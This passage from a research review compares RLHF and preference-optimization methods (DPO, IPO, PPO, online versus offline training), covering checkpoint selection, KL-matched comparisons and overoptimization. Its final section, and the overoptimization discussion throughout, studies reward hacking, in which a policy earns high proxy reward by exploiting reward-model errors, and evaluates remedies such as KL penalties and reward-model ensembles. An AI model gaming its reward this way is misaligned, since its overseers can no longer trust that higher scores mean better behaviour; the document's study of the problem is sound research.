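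Many runs with weak regularization did best after only 25% of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept rising. With 128 pairs per update, the epoch was about 720 updates long, so these runs peaked at about update 180, only 30 updates after the learning rate reached its full value. A table of end-of-epoch results would compare many of these models well after their best point.

Stopping late also harms some methods more than others. At the same nominal regularization strength, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimization. A comparison at the end of the epoch would therefore tend to favour IPO more than one at 25% of the epoch. Model size also mattered, since the smallest model reached much higher KLs and began to overoptimize almost immediately.

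The position of each peak is only approximate, because a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points and only a handful of checkpoints were measured. But the win rate rose and then fell with all three methods, and Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

They also fitted Gao and colleagues' logarithmic PPO formula to the win rates. Its error was about half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but they don't show that the logarithmic formula is the right one for direct alignment, so the percentages calculated from it are only a rough guide to these methods.

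In one of their comparisons, the ranking depended on KL. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. The penalized version reached higher length-corrected win rates, but it did worse than the standard version at low KL. Researchers who tested only strongly regularized models might have concluded that the penalty was harmful.

The peak can also come later. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained larger models on a different dataset, UltraFeedback. For every base model they tried, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. A fixed rule such as "train for one epoch" would have stopped these runs before or near their peak, but many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs long after theirs.

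Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, trains several versions of the model on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all of them give a high probability. With enough versions, its win rate rose and then levelled off. After DPO's peak, stopping both runs later makes PEPO's lead look larger, even if PEPO has stopped improving.

Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization, reporting each method at its best epoch. With a Llama 8B model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while χ²PO won 70.7% and a combination of DPO with supervised fine-tuning won 69.7%. The standard errors were about 1.5 points. PEPO's lead can't come from stopping the other methods too late, because each is reported at its best epoch. If the epochs were chosen by these same win rates, all three figures are probably slightly too high, but that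 wouldn't explain a gap of more than 5 points.

### Why the loss doesn't locate the peak

It is hard to stop training at the right time because validation loss often doesn't begin to rise when true quality begins to fall. Barla and colleagues report that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was strongly related to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy and win rate seemed weakly linked, but only because larger models did better on both. The link disappeared among models of the same size.

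Rafailov and colleagues give an example that helps explain this. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives each of them a probability of one half or gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all the probability on the third response, even if that response is terrible. New votes on the first two responses wouldn't reveal the difference, but judging responses that the policy generates would.

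Validation loss is also unreliable for choosing between whole runs. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of settings. For each size, they took the run with the lowest final validation loss and rated its chat benchmark performance on a scale from 0 (the best run) to 1 (the worst). The average was 0.62. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss performed worst.

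DPO losses at different values of the regularization parameter β aren't directly comparable, because the loss itself depends on β. Even among runs with the same β, the correlation between rankings by loss and by average benchmark score varied from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

### Recomputing results under different selection rules

Even with a better score, researchers must decide how to use it. *Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best checkpoint after a run of fixed length from early stopping, which ends the run when a condition is met. A common condition, called patience, is that the score hasn't improved for a set number of evaluations. Early stopping saves computation, but it can end a run during a temporary dip and miss a later improvement. The two procedures can therefore select different checkpoints even when applied to the same run with the same score.

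*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests how much such choices affect a full set of results. It studies reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, where software can check the answers. During training, the model writes a solution, then returns to one point in it and writes two alternative continuations. Differences in the outcomes help show which steps mattered. The paper compares two older ways of choosing the branching point with two new ones that look for a change in the answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point.

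Three models, two subjects and four branching methods gave 24 combinations. The main results use the checkpoint with the highest average score from each run. The paper then recalculates them using the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and again using the checkpoint at a fixed number of steps common to each group.

In mathematics, one of the new branching methods had the highest average for all three models under every rule. In the main results, it led the better of the older methods by 4.2 points for Nemotron-9B, 2.6 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.9 for Qwen3-4B. Smaller differences were less stable across rules. In programming with Qwen3-4B, all four methods were within 0.8 points. A new method led 32.2 to 31.8 in the main results, but an older one led at the fixed number of steps. In mathematics with OLMo-3-7B, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2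 at the fixed number of steps.

Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark, rather than using a fixed number of steps, raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 for the new ones. These gains were larger than some of the leads between methods, but they were similar for both groups, so the main conclusions did not change. The size of a lead can still depend considerably on the stopping point. In programming with OLMo-3-7B, the best method led the next by 3.4 points in the main results, but by only 1.6 when the comparison was limited to the first 440 steps.

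### Choosing a checkpoint or keeping the last one

The highest score among a run's checkpoints may be partly luck. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested how much of the apparent gain from picking that checkpoint remains on new questions. In 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points of accuracy, so there seemed to be plenty to gain by choosing well.

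They tried three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first used accuracy on a validation set. The second took the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The third used validation loss. The table gives the average gain over the last checkpoint on separate test questions, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The mathematics runs had just over 300 validation examples each, and the common-sense runs had 1,024.

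| Selection by | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common-sense questions, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement among checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and neither of the other rules gave a clear gain. The intervals are consistent with a small average gain from selection, but they make one of more than about 0.4 points unlikely in these experiments. Choosing by validation accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 mathematical set-ups and hurt in 10.

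Chang and colleagues also measured how much a score rises when researchers use the same questions to choose a checkpoint and to report its accuracy. They split the test questions in half and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was specific to the questions used to choose it. A new method could appear more than a point better than a baseline only because its developers reported its best-scoring checkpoint on the test but the baseline's last checkpoint.

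*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* mainly rewards correct answers, and its benchmarks test for correct answers too. Chang and colleagues train models to imitate written solutions. Neither study uses a learned preference reward model whose errors training could exploit, and exploiting those errors is the main cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. So although the last checkpoint did about as well as a chosen one in supervised fine-tuning, that is little reason to trust the last checkpoint of a DPO or PPO run.

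### When stopping matters much and when it matters little

The stopping point matters most when at least one run goes far past its peak, which is more likely with a small reward model, weak regularization or a long run. The stopping point also matters when one method moves away from the reference policy much faster than another.

The stopping point matters less when both runs stop reasonably near their peaks. Under Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, a run that stops anywhere between half and one and a half times the ideal distance keeps at least 85% of the gain. If training can raise the win rate by 20 points, stopping in that range loses at most about 3 of them. That loss could reverse a lead of one or two points, but not ten. A run that stops at twice the ideal distance loses nearly 8 points.

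Rankings can also change when no run goes badly wrong. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their DPO settings by average score on eleven benchmarks, once after about 30% of training and again at the end. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.63 for the one with 14 billion. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of settings in seven changes order at a correlation of 0.90, and more than one in four at 0.63. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at 30% was also the best at the end. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of stopping early from variation between runs with the same settings.

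## What do comparisons along whole curves show about competing methods?

Comparing methods at equal KL prevents one from looking better just because its run ended at a more favorable distance from the reference policy. The choice of reward measure and the tuning of each method can still decide which one scores higher. If the vertical axis shows proxy reward, the method with the higher curve raises the proxy more efficiently, but its responses may be no better. If researchers tuned one method carefully but ran the other with default settings, part of the gap between the curves comes from the difference in tuning.

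### DPO against PPO on film reviews

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO included a frontier plot. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening words of other reviews positively. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, always marking the more positive continuation as preferred, and later scored the checkpoints. Because the classifier defines what counts as good in this experiment, the plot's vertical axis shows true reward.

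Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO with four values of β between 0.05 and 5, and PPO with four target KLs between 3 and 12 nats. They also tested supervised fine-tuning on the preferred continuations and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred continuations and lowers that of rejected ones. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL. It even beat two versions of PPO that received the classifier's score directly, instead of the score of a reward model trained on the pairs. One version used a standard implementation, and for the other they normalized the rewards and tuned more of the settings.

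PPO with the true reward is meant to reach the ideal frontier F(K), which no policy can exceed, including one trained with DPO. Suppose, using invented figures, that DPO earned a reward of 0.90 and PPO earned 0.80 at the same KL. The highest possible reward at that KL would be at least 0.90, so PPO would have fallen short of it by at least 0.10. Errors in a reward model couldn't explain the shortfall, because this version of PPO didn't use one. The cause would have to be a problem with the optimization, such as noisy updates, too little training, unsuitable settings or a limitation of PPO itself.

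The plot is therefore good evidence that DPO was easier to run well on this task, but little evidence that training a reward model first lowers the best achievable quality. The earlier comparisons of PPO with the ideal frontier, by Ziegler and colleagues and by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, differ on whether better training would close such a gap.

The task also suited DPO because every label agreed with the true reward. Human labels contain mistakes and biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and the plot can't show how well either method handles them.

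Rafailov and colleagues had no true reward to plot for a more realistic task, summarizing Reddit posts, so they compared win rates instead of plotting reward against KL. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. The researchers had hardly tuned β for DPO, so its win rate may understate how well it can perform.

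In direct comparisons of the two methods' summaries, the result depended on the judge. Human raters preferred DPO's summary in 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 preferred it in 54% when the instructions asked for a concise summary of the important points, but in only 47% when they didn't mention concision. Measuring KL would not have prevented the change in instructions from reversing GPT-4's preference.

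### Later comparisons of DPO and PPO

If PPO's shortfall came from the way researchers ran it, a better implementation should reduce it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on improving PPO's implementation, according to *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods on a broader set of tasks. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used five preference datasets. DPO learned directly from each dataset, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. The vertical axis is the average score on 11 benchmarks, which is much closer to true quality than a proxy reward. PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.1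 to 1.2 points. The table averages their results over the five datasets.

| Benchmarks | Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Overall | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |

PPO's lead on safety comes entirely from one dataset of conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. DPO led by an average of 0.2 points on the other four datasets. PPO's lead in coding is more consistent, but much of it comes from DPO making the starting model worse.

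Compared with the starting model, DPO gained more truthfulness than PPO but lost more safety and coding ability. One would expect this pattern if the DPO models had moved further from the reference policy. In that case, stronger regularization might have preserved their coding ability but made them somewhat less truthful, and part of PPO's lead would come from staying closer to the reference policy. This explanation is a guess, because the comparison reports one set of scores for each method and dataset, without KL values. Ivison and colleagues do say that tuning β was important for PPO's performance.

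PPO can also benefit from a better reward model, whereas DPO doesn't use one. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs, PPO's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. With best-of-16 sampling from the starting model, the same replacement raised the average on benchmarks that require long answers from 56.9 to 61.1. The two averages cover different benchmarks, but the contrast suggests that PPO used little of what the larger reward model had learned. That would fit the earlier evidence that PPO often stops well short of the ideal frontier.

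The 2023 plot shows DPO doing better than PPO at equal KL with perfect labels. This doesn't contradict the 2024 scores, which are slightly higher for PPO but were obtained with imperfect labels and at unknown KLs.

### The same loss, online and offline

DPO and PPO differ in their loss functions, in whether they use a reward model and in where their training responses come from. Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the response source by using the IPO loss in both an offline and an online version. In the offline version, the policy learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, it generated two responses to each prompt during training, and a proxy preference model trained on the same fixed pairs selected the better one. A preference model is like a reward model but compares two responses directly.

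Tang and colleagues used four datasets, covering summarization, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs. The policies and the proxy had 770 million parameters each. The team plotted the KL of many checkpoints against their gold win rate over a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model.

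Quality rose and then fell with both versions. At equal KL the online version generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarization and helpful dialogue than for the other two. With 2,048 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.1 percentage points. Tang and colleagues estimated KL from 256 responses. If the log-ratios are as variable as in Schulman's example, the estimate for a checkpoint at 8 nats should be within about a quarter of a nat of the true value. Noise of that size can shift individual points, but it is unlikely to produce the same ordering on four datasets.

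Tang and colleagues tuned the offline version more than the online one. Online training used a single setting of 4,000 updates, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. For offline training, they combined results from three learning rates, three values of β and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 updates. This design favours the offline version because extra runs tend to raise a frontier, and a wider search could only have raised the online frontier.

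The online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization task, so good tuning might explain some of its lead there. Tuning is a weaker explanation for helpful dialogue, where the gap was also large and Tang and colleagues hadn't tuned the online version at all.

Methods compared at equal KL can require different amounts of resources. With 32 prompts per update, an online run generated and labelled about 128,000 new pairs and also needed a preference model. Tang and colleagues deliberately left compute out of the comparison. A developer with a small budget might still prefer offline training, even if its frontier is lower.

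### Why online responses help

The online policy seems to do better because it learns from responses similar to those it would currently write. To test whether the greater variety of responses in online data explains the advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. Training on the shuffled data, which contained exactly the same responses, improved little on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena conversations. When they kept the original order, offline training reproduced the online run. A little shuffling did no harm, but more made the policy considerably worse.

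Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policies, which had high win rates, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model worked better, even though that model was weaker.

Offline policies were better than online policies at telling good responses from bad, so an inability to tell them apart doesn't explain why the offline policies wrote worse responses. Used as classifiers on the original pairs, offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy, while online policies stayed below 50%.

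The offline loss may be part of the reason, because a policy can lower it by making both responses in a pair less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Tang and colleagues observed that the probability of the preferred responses fell in all their experiments, most steeply in offline training. The lost probability goes to other responses, many of which nobody has compared. Making those responses more probable increases KL without any direct evidence that they are good. Online training produces some of them and gets feedback on them.

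### Six losses with similar curves

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, held the data fixed and varied the loss instead. It showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC each apply a standard classification loss to the margin m between the preferred and rejected responses. Other classification losses therefore give new methods, and the paper tested three of these.

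At the start of training, the margins m are close to zero, where a smooth loss is approximately quadratic. The loss's slope at m = 0 pushes the policy toward the preferred response, and its curvature keeps the policy near the reference. The ratio of curvature to slope determines how strong the regularization is compared with IPO's.

| Loss | Formula | IPO β with the same initial effect | Effect when m is large |
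|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | β | Pushes m back towards 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | β | None |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | No equivalent | None |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | β | Keeps raising m, more and more weakly |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | β/2 | Keeps raising m, more and more weakly |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^m)² | β/2 | Keeps raising m, more and more weakly |

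For example, the logistic loss has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero, so the ratio of curvature to slope has magnitude 1/2. Early in training, DPO with β = 2 therefore regularizes the policy about as strongly as IPO with β = 1. The hinge loss is a straight line near zero, so it has no curvature there and can't be compared this way.

For each loss, Tang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a wide range of β values and two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 updates, with an evaluation every 2,000. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters judged the results, so win rate again measures true quality as the experiment defines it. All six losses had broadly similar curves of win rate against KL, with peaks of about the same height at about the same KL. The exponential loss may have done slightly better, but the difference was too small to be sure.

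The losses reached those peaks at different values of β. The two squared losses did best near 1, and most of the others near 10. The best value for the logistic loss was near 1 in one analysis and near 10 in another. The exponential loss did best at a higher β than the squared loss, even though both have the same ratio at zero, so behaviour at larger margins must matter too.

Runs of the logistic loss with neighbouring values of β together formed one curve. With β = 0.01, the policy moved quickly to a high KL and its quality declined, while with β = 100 it stayed close to the reference policy and improved little. Between these extremes, a developer could reach much the same KL and win rate by changing either β or the length of training.

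Comparing methods at the same nominal β is therefore misleading. If researchers set β = 1 for every loss, they would test IPO near its best β but several other methods far below their best values. IPO would probably look better, even though every method could have reached a similar peak. The same problem may explain part of IPO's advantage at the end of training in the 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms described above.

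β controls KL only indirectly in all these losses. The regularizing term penalizes squared differences in log-ratio on the responses in the dataset. A true KL penalty has a gradient of similar form, but it uses responses from the current policy. Tang and colleagues found that the two quantities moved together while the policy was close to the reference. With small β they came apart, and the choice of loss then made little difference to KL.

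The evidence for equal frontiers is limited to one summarization task, and Tang and colleagues judged the curves similar by eye, without fitting them or estimating the uncertainty. When they repeated the comparison on 2,000 summaries with a different judge, Google's PaLM 2, the losses again performed similarly, but the best β was between 0.1 and 1. The best β may therefore depend on the judge and the training setup as well as the loss.

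### Q-learning in place of PPO

More recent papers use frontier plots to support new methods. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, replaced PPO with an algorithm they call KLQ. Q-learning methods estimate how much reward will follow from each possible action, which here is the choice of the next token. KLQ defines that estimate as

Q = V + τ · (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference)

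V is the future reward, minus KL penalties, expected before the model chooses the token, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Because the policy appears in the formula, improving the reward estimates automatically changes the policy. Brown and colleagues proved that an idealized form of KLQ makes the same updates as a modified form of PPO.

Brown and colleagues compared PPO and KLQ on summarization and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They plotted the final model for each value of τ and drew a smoothed curve through the results. The curves were very similar, and the researchers attributed most of the differences to noise. They used default settings that someone else had already optimized for PPO, so the comparison probably favours PPO, and tuning KLQ's settings might put it ahead.

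The vertical axis shows the score from the reward model used in training, applied to held-out prompts. These scores can show that the two algorithms optimize the proxy about equally well, but they can't reveal overoptimization. When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to compare the responses, it preferred KLQ's at every value of τ on both datasets.

That second result is weaker than it looks. Each comparison used 32 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 9 points for a win rate near 50%. The judge compared every pair in both orders, which corrects for position bias but doesn't add prompts. Brown and colleagues also reused the 32 prompts for every τ, so agreement across values of τ is only partly independent evidence. Models with the same τ may also differ in KL. KLQ may produce better responses at a given proxy reward, but finding out would take more prompts and a comparison of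 models matched by KL.

### A separate β for each preference pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair during training based on how a policy trained with a slightly different β would score the pair. Training a new model for every β would take far too much compute, so ε-DPO approximates those policies. It takes the difference between the token scores of the current policy and the reference, and scales it up slightly to imitate a lower β or down slightly to imitate a higher one.

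The program lowers β for a pair of responses if the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows steadily as β falls, raises β if the gap grows steadily as β rises, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. With β = 0.1 and an adjustment size ε of 0.1, the lower value would be 0.091 and the higher one 0.111. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

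Lee and colleagues plotted win rate against KL for Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained each method with four values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5. To measure win rate, they used a model called PairRM to compare the responses with the preferred responses in the test data. PairRM was not used in training, so the win rate is an estimate of true quality, though only as accurate as PairRM.

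The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. ε-DPO also did better at equal KL than TR-DPO, a method that periodically updates the reference policy during training. TR-DPO moved further from the original reference than DPO or ε-DPO without a matching gain in quality. Lee and colleagues gave each method the same four values of β, which is fairer than testing a single one. But four models per method cover each frontier sparsely and could easily miss the peak of DPO's curve.

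The paper's main benchmark results don't include KL. With Llama 3 8B, ε-DPO scored 46.4 on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3 for DPO, a score Lee and colleagues took from the paper that introduced SimPO. They found that a larger ε made both KL and the AlpacaEval score rise faster within an epoch, so some of the six-point lead may come from moving further from the reference model in the same amount of training.

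In the same table, DPO scores 4.7 points above IPO with Llama 3 8B and 6.5 points above it with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, the two losses had similar frontiers. Both results could be right, since the models, data and benchmarks are different. But without KLs, we can't tell whether DPO has a better frontier on these tasks or its checkpoint is just at a better point on a similar frontier.

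### PPO with two KL penalties

PPO normally keeps the policy near two other models. The KL penalty holds it near the original reference, while the limit on each update holds it near its most recent version. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restrictions increasingly conflict as training moves the policy away from the reference. Their alternative, Dual-PPO, uses a weighted penalty for both distances:

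β · [α · KL(policy ‖ reference) + (1 − α) · KL(policy ‖ recent policy)]

This is equivalent to penalizing the distance from a single model whose probabilities are a weighted geometric average of the two models' probabilities. As the policy improves, this target moves with it.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers, using rewards from a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. They tested Dual-PPO and Dual-PPO-Clip, a version that keeps PPO's usual limit on each update. Both had higher reward–KL frontiers than PPO, and their lead grew as KL increased. The table shows the settings and results from their main comparison. Its third row gives the actual weight on the distance from the reference, which is α times β.

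| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on KL from reference | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Mean reward | 9.07 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| Win rate over starting model | 80.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |

The two dual methods had a much weaker penalty for moving away from the reference, so they may have earned more reward simply by moving further. Varying β for all three methods in the frontier plot addresses this objection, but it doesn't remove the differences in learning rate and number of passes. He and colleagues searched over five values of both α and β for the dual methods, but only over β for PPO, which they describe as sensitive to its settings. To show that the second KL penalty causes the improvement, they would need to run PPO with the learning rate and number of passes they used for Dual-PPO.

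Qwen2-72B-Instruct provided the training reward and also scored the final answers, so the vertical axis shows proxy reward. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's preferences would do well on every measure in the table.

The main method in the paper, DAR, uses the same pair of penalties in a simpler training procedure. It trains the policy to imitate several of its own responses, with more weight on those with high rewards. DAR's frontier is above those of the older reinforcement-learning methods on all three datasets tested, but its horizontal axis is different. It shows the combined KL that the training objective penalizes, with α = 0.1, instead of the KL from the original reference.

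Suppose a policy is 20 nats from the reference and 0.1 nats from its most recent version. Its combined KL is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 nats. It would appear near 2 nats on a plot with the older methods, even though it is 20 nats from the reference. This shifts DAR's curve to the left, so the plot can't show whether DAR gets more reward than the older methods at the same distance from the reference.

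Better evidence for DAR comes from a comparison without KL. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no part in training, compared each method's best checkpoint with the starting model. Averaged over three seeds, DAR won 98% of comparisons on summarization, while the best older reinforcement-learning method won 83%. On helpful dialogue, they won 93% and 88%, and on harmless dialogue both won about 86%. Stopping the older methods at the wrong time is unlikely to explain the 15-point lead on summarization, since each was judged at its best checkpoint, but differences in tuning or in how far the policies moved from the starting model could still explain it.

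### Spreading the reward over tokens

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores only the complete response, so PPO gets no direct signal about which of perhaps hundreds of tokens led to the score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token contributed to the model's final calculation. If a three-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

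The rewards still add up to 2, so every response has the same total as before. The optimal policy is therefore unchanged, and so is the ideal frontier for the proxy. Spreading the reward can help PPO get closer to that frontier, or reach the same point in fewer steps, but it can't raise the frontier.

Adding the token rewards to the usual final score would give this response a total reward of 4. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so with a fixed KL penalty the optimal policy would be further from the reference. A higher reward at the end of training could then come from weaker regularization. Chan and colleagues avoid this by taking a weighted average of the token rewards and the final score, which keeps the total constant.

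They report faster and more stable training and, in some cases, better final policies. A faster method will usually have moved further from the reference policy after the same number of steps, so a difference in speed is enough reason to compare the methods along their whole curves.

### Which gaps remain at equal KL

The advantage of online over offline training has the strongest support. It appears over a range of KL on four datasets and on a measure of true quality, even though the design allowed more settings for offline training. But its size depends on the task and the model. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the better of two responses, the advantage disappeared on the Chatbot Arena conversations. It also shrank slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

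Comparing whole curves shrinks the gaps between offline losses the most, because much of the difference at a given β comes from a difference in KL. PPO and KLQ are also hard to tell apart along the curve, at least by proxy reward. These results suggest that changing the responses a policy learns from can move its whole frontier, while changing the shape of the loss mostly moves the policy along it. The two studies behind this suggestion used similar T5 models and share many authors, so it needs testing on other models and by other groups.

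The comparison between DPO and PPO remains open. To settle it, researchers would have to tune both methods, train them on imperfect labels and plot an independent measure of quality against each policy's KL from the same reference. None of the DPO–PPO experiments above does all of this.

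## Do remedies for reward hacking beat a plain run stopped in time?

Reward hacking, the main cause of overoptimization, means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy. Researchers usually test a remedy by training with and without it for the same number of steps and comparing the final models. If the plain run has passed its peak quality by then, anything that slows the policy's movement away from its starting point will look better, even if the plain run reached the same quality earlier. A better test compares the remedy with the plain run's best checkpoint.

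### Slowing a run down or raising its peak

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO runs, R(d) = d · (α − β log d), can illustrate the difference. Suppose a plain run has α = 1 and β = 0.5 and ends at 25 nats. One remedy only limits how far the policy moves, so the run follows the same curve but settles at 9 nats. Another makes the reward model harder to exploit, which lowers the fitted β to 0.4.

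| Run | Final KL (nats) | Final gold reward | Lead over plain run's last checkpoint | Lead over plain run's best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Brake | 9 | 1.35 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Better reward model | 25 | 1.78 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The plain run's best checkpoint is slightly better than the run with the brake. Comparing last checkpoints makes the brake look like a large improvement and almost doubles the apparent benefit of the better reward model, though that model does raise quality.

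On a plot of gold reward against KL, the braked run's checkpoints lie on the plain run's curve and cluster at 9 nats. With the better reward model, the curve is higher everywhere beyond 1 nat and has a higher peak.

A remedy could also match the plain run up to its peak and then level off instead of declining. The best achievable quality would be no higher, but developers would no longer have to find the right moment to stop. This is useful because finding that moment requires measuring true quality during training, which can be expensive. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore choose the plain run's checkpoint using measurements that a developer could afford.

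### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. A plot of proxy reward alone would have made the penalty look like an improvement, when it had only widened the gap between proxy and gold.

The gold reward depended only on KL, so stopping an unpenalized run early at a given KL gave the same gold reward as letting a penalized run settle at that KL.

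Gao and colleagues warned that this equivalence might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. In a later online discussion of the paper, they explained that they had inferred it from overlapping curves and were less confident in it than in their other results. They had no data at hand on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL were close to each other, and two policies equally far from the reference can still write quite different responses.

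Other ways of slowing the policy's change may not be equivalent to stopping early. Like an explicit KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization, for reasons Gao and colleagues could not explain.

### Ensembles of reward models

Improving the reward model should raise the curve itself. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change gold reward, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

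Gao and colleagues also calculated the possible effect of retraining the reward model on fresh preferences during a run. If α and β stay the same after each retraining and the distances d add up, dividing the run into k equal stages raises the final gold reward by β · d · log k. With β = 0.5, two stages would add 0.69 at a KL divergence of 4 nats, where d = 2. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

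Coste and colleagues tried to make the reward more robust without new data. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the models give a response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The first method takes the average, 3, so one model's error can still raise the reward. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, 2. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives 1 if the multiple is 0.5.

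The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In PPO, both the worst-case and the uncertainty-weighted reward reduced overoptimization without a KL penalty and prevented it with a small penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

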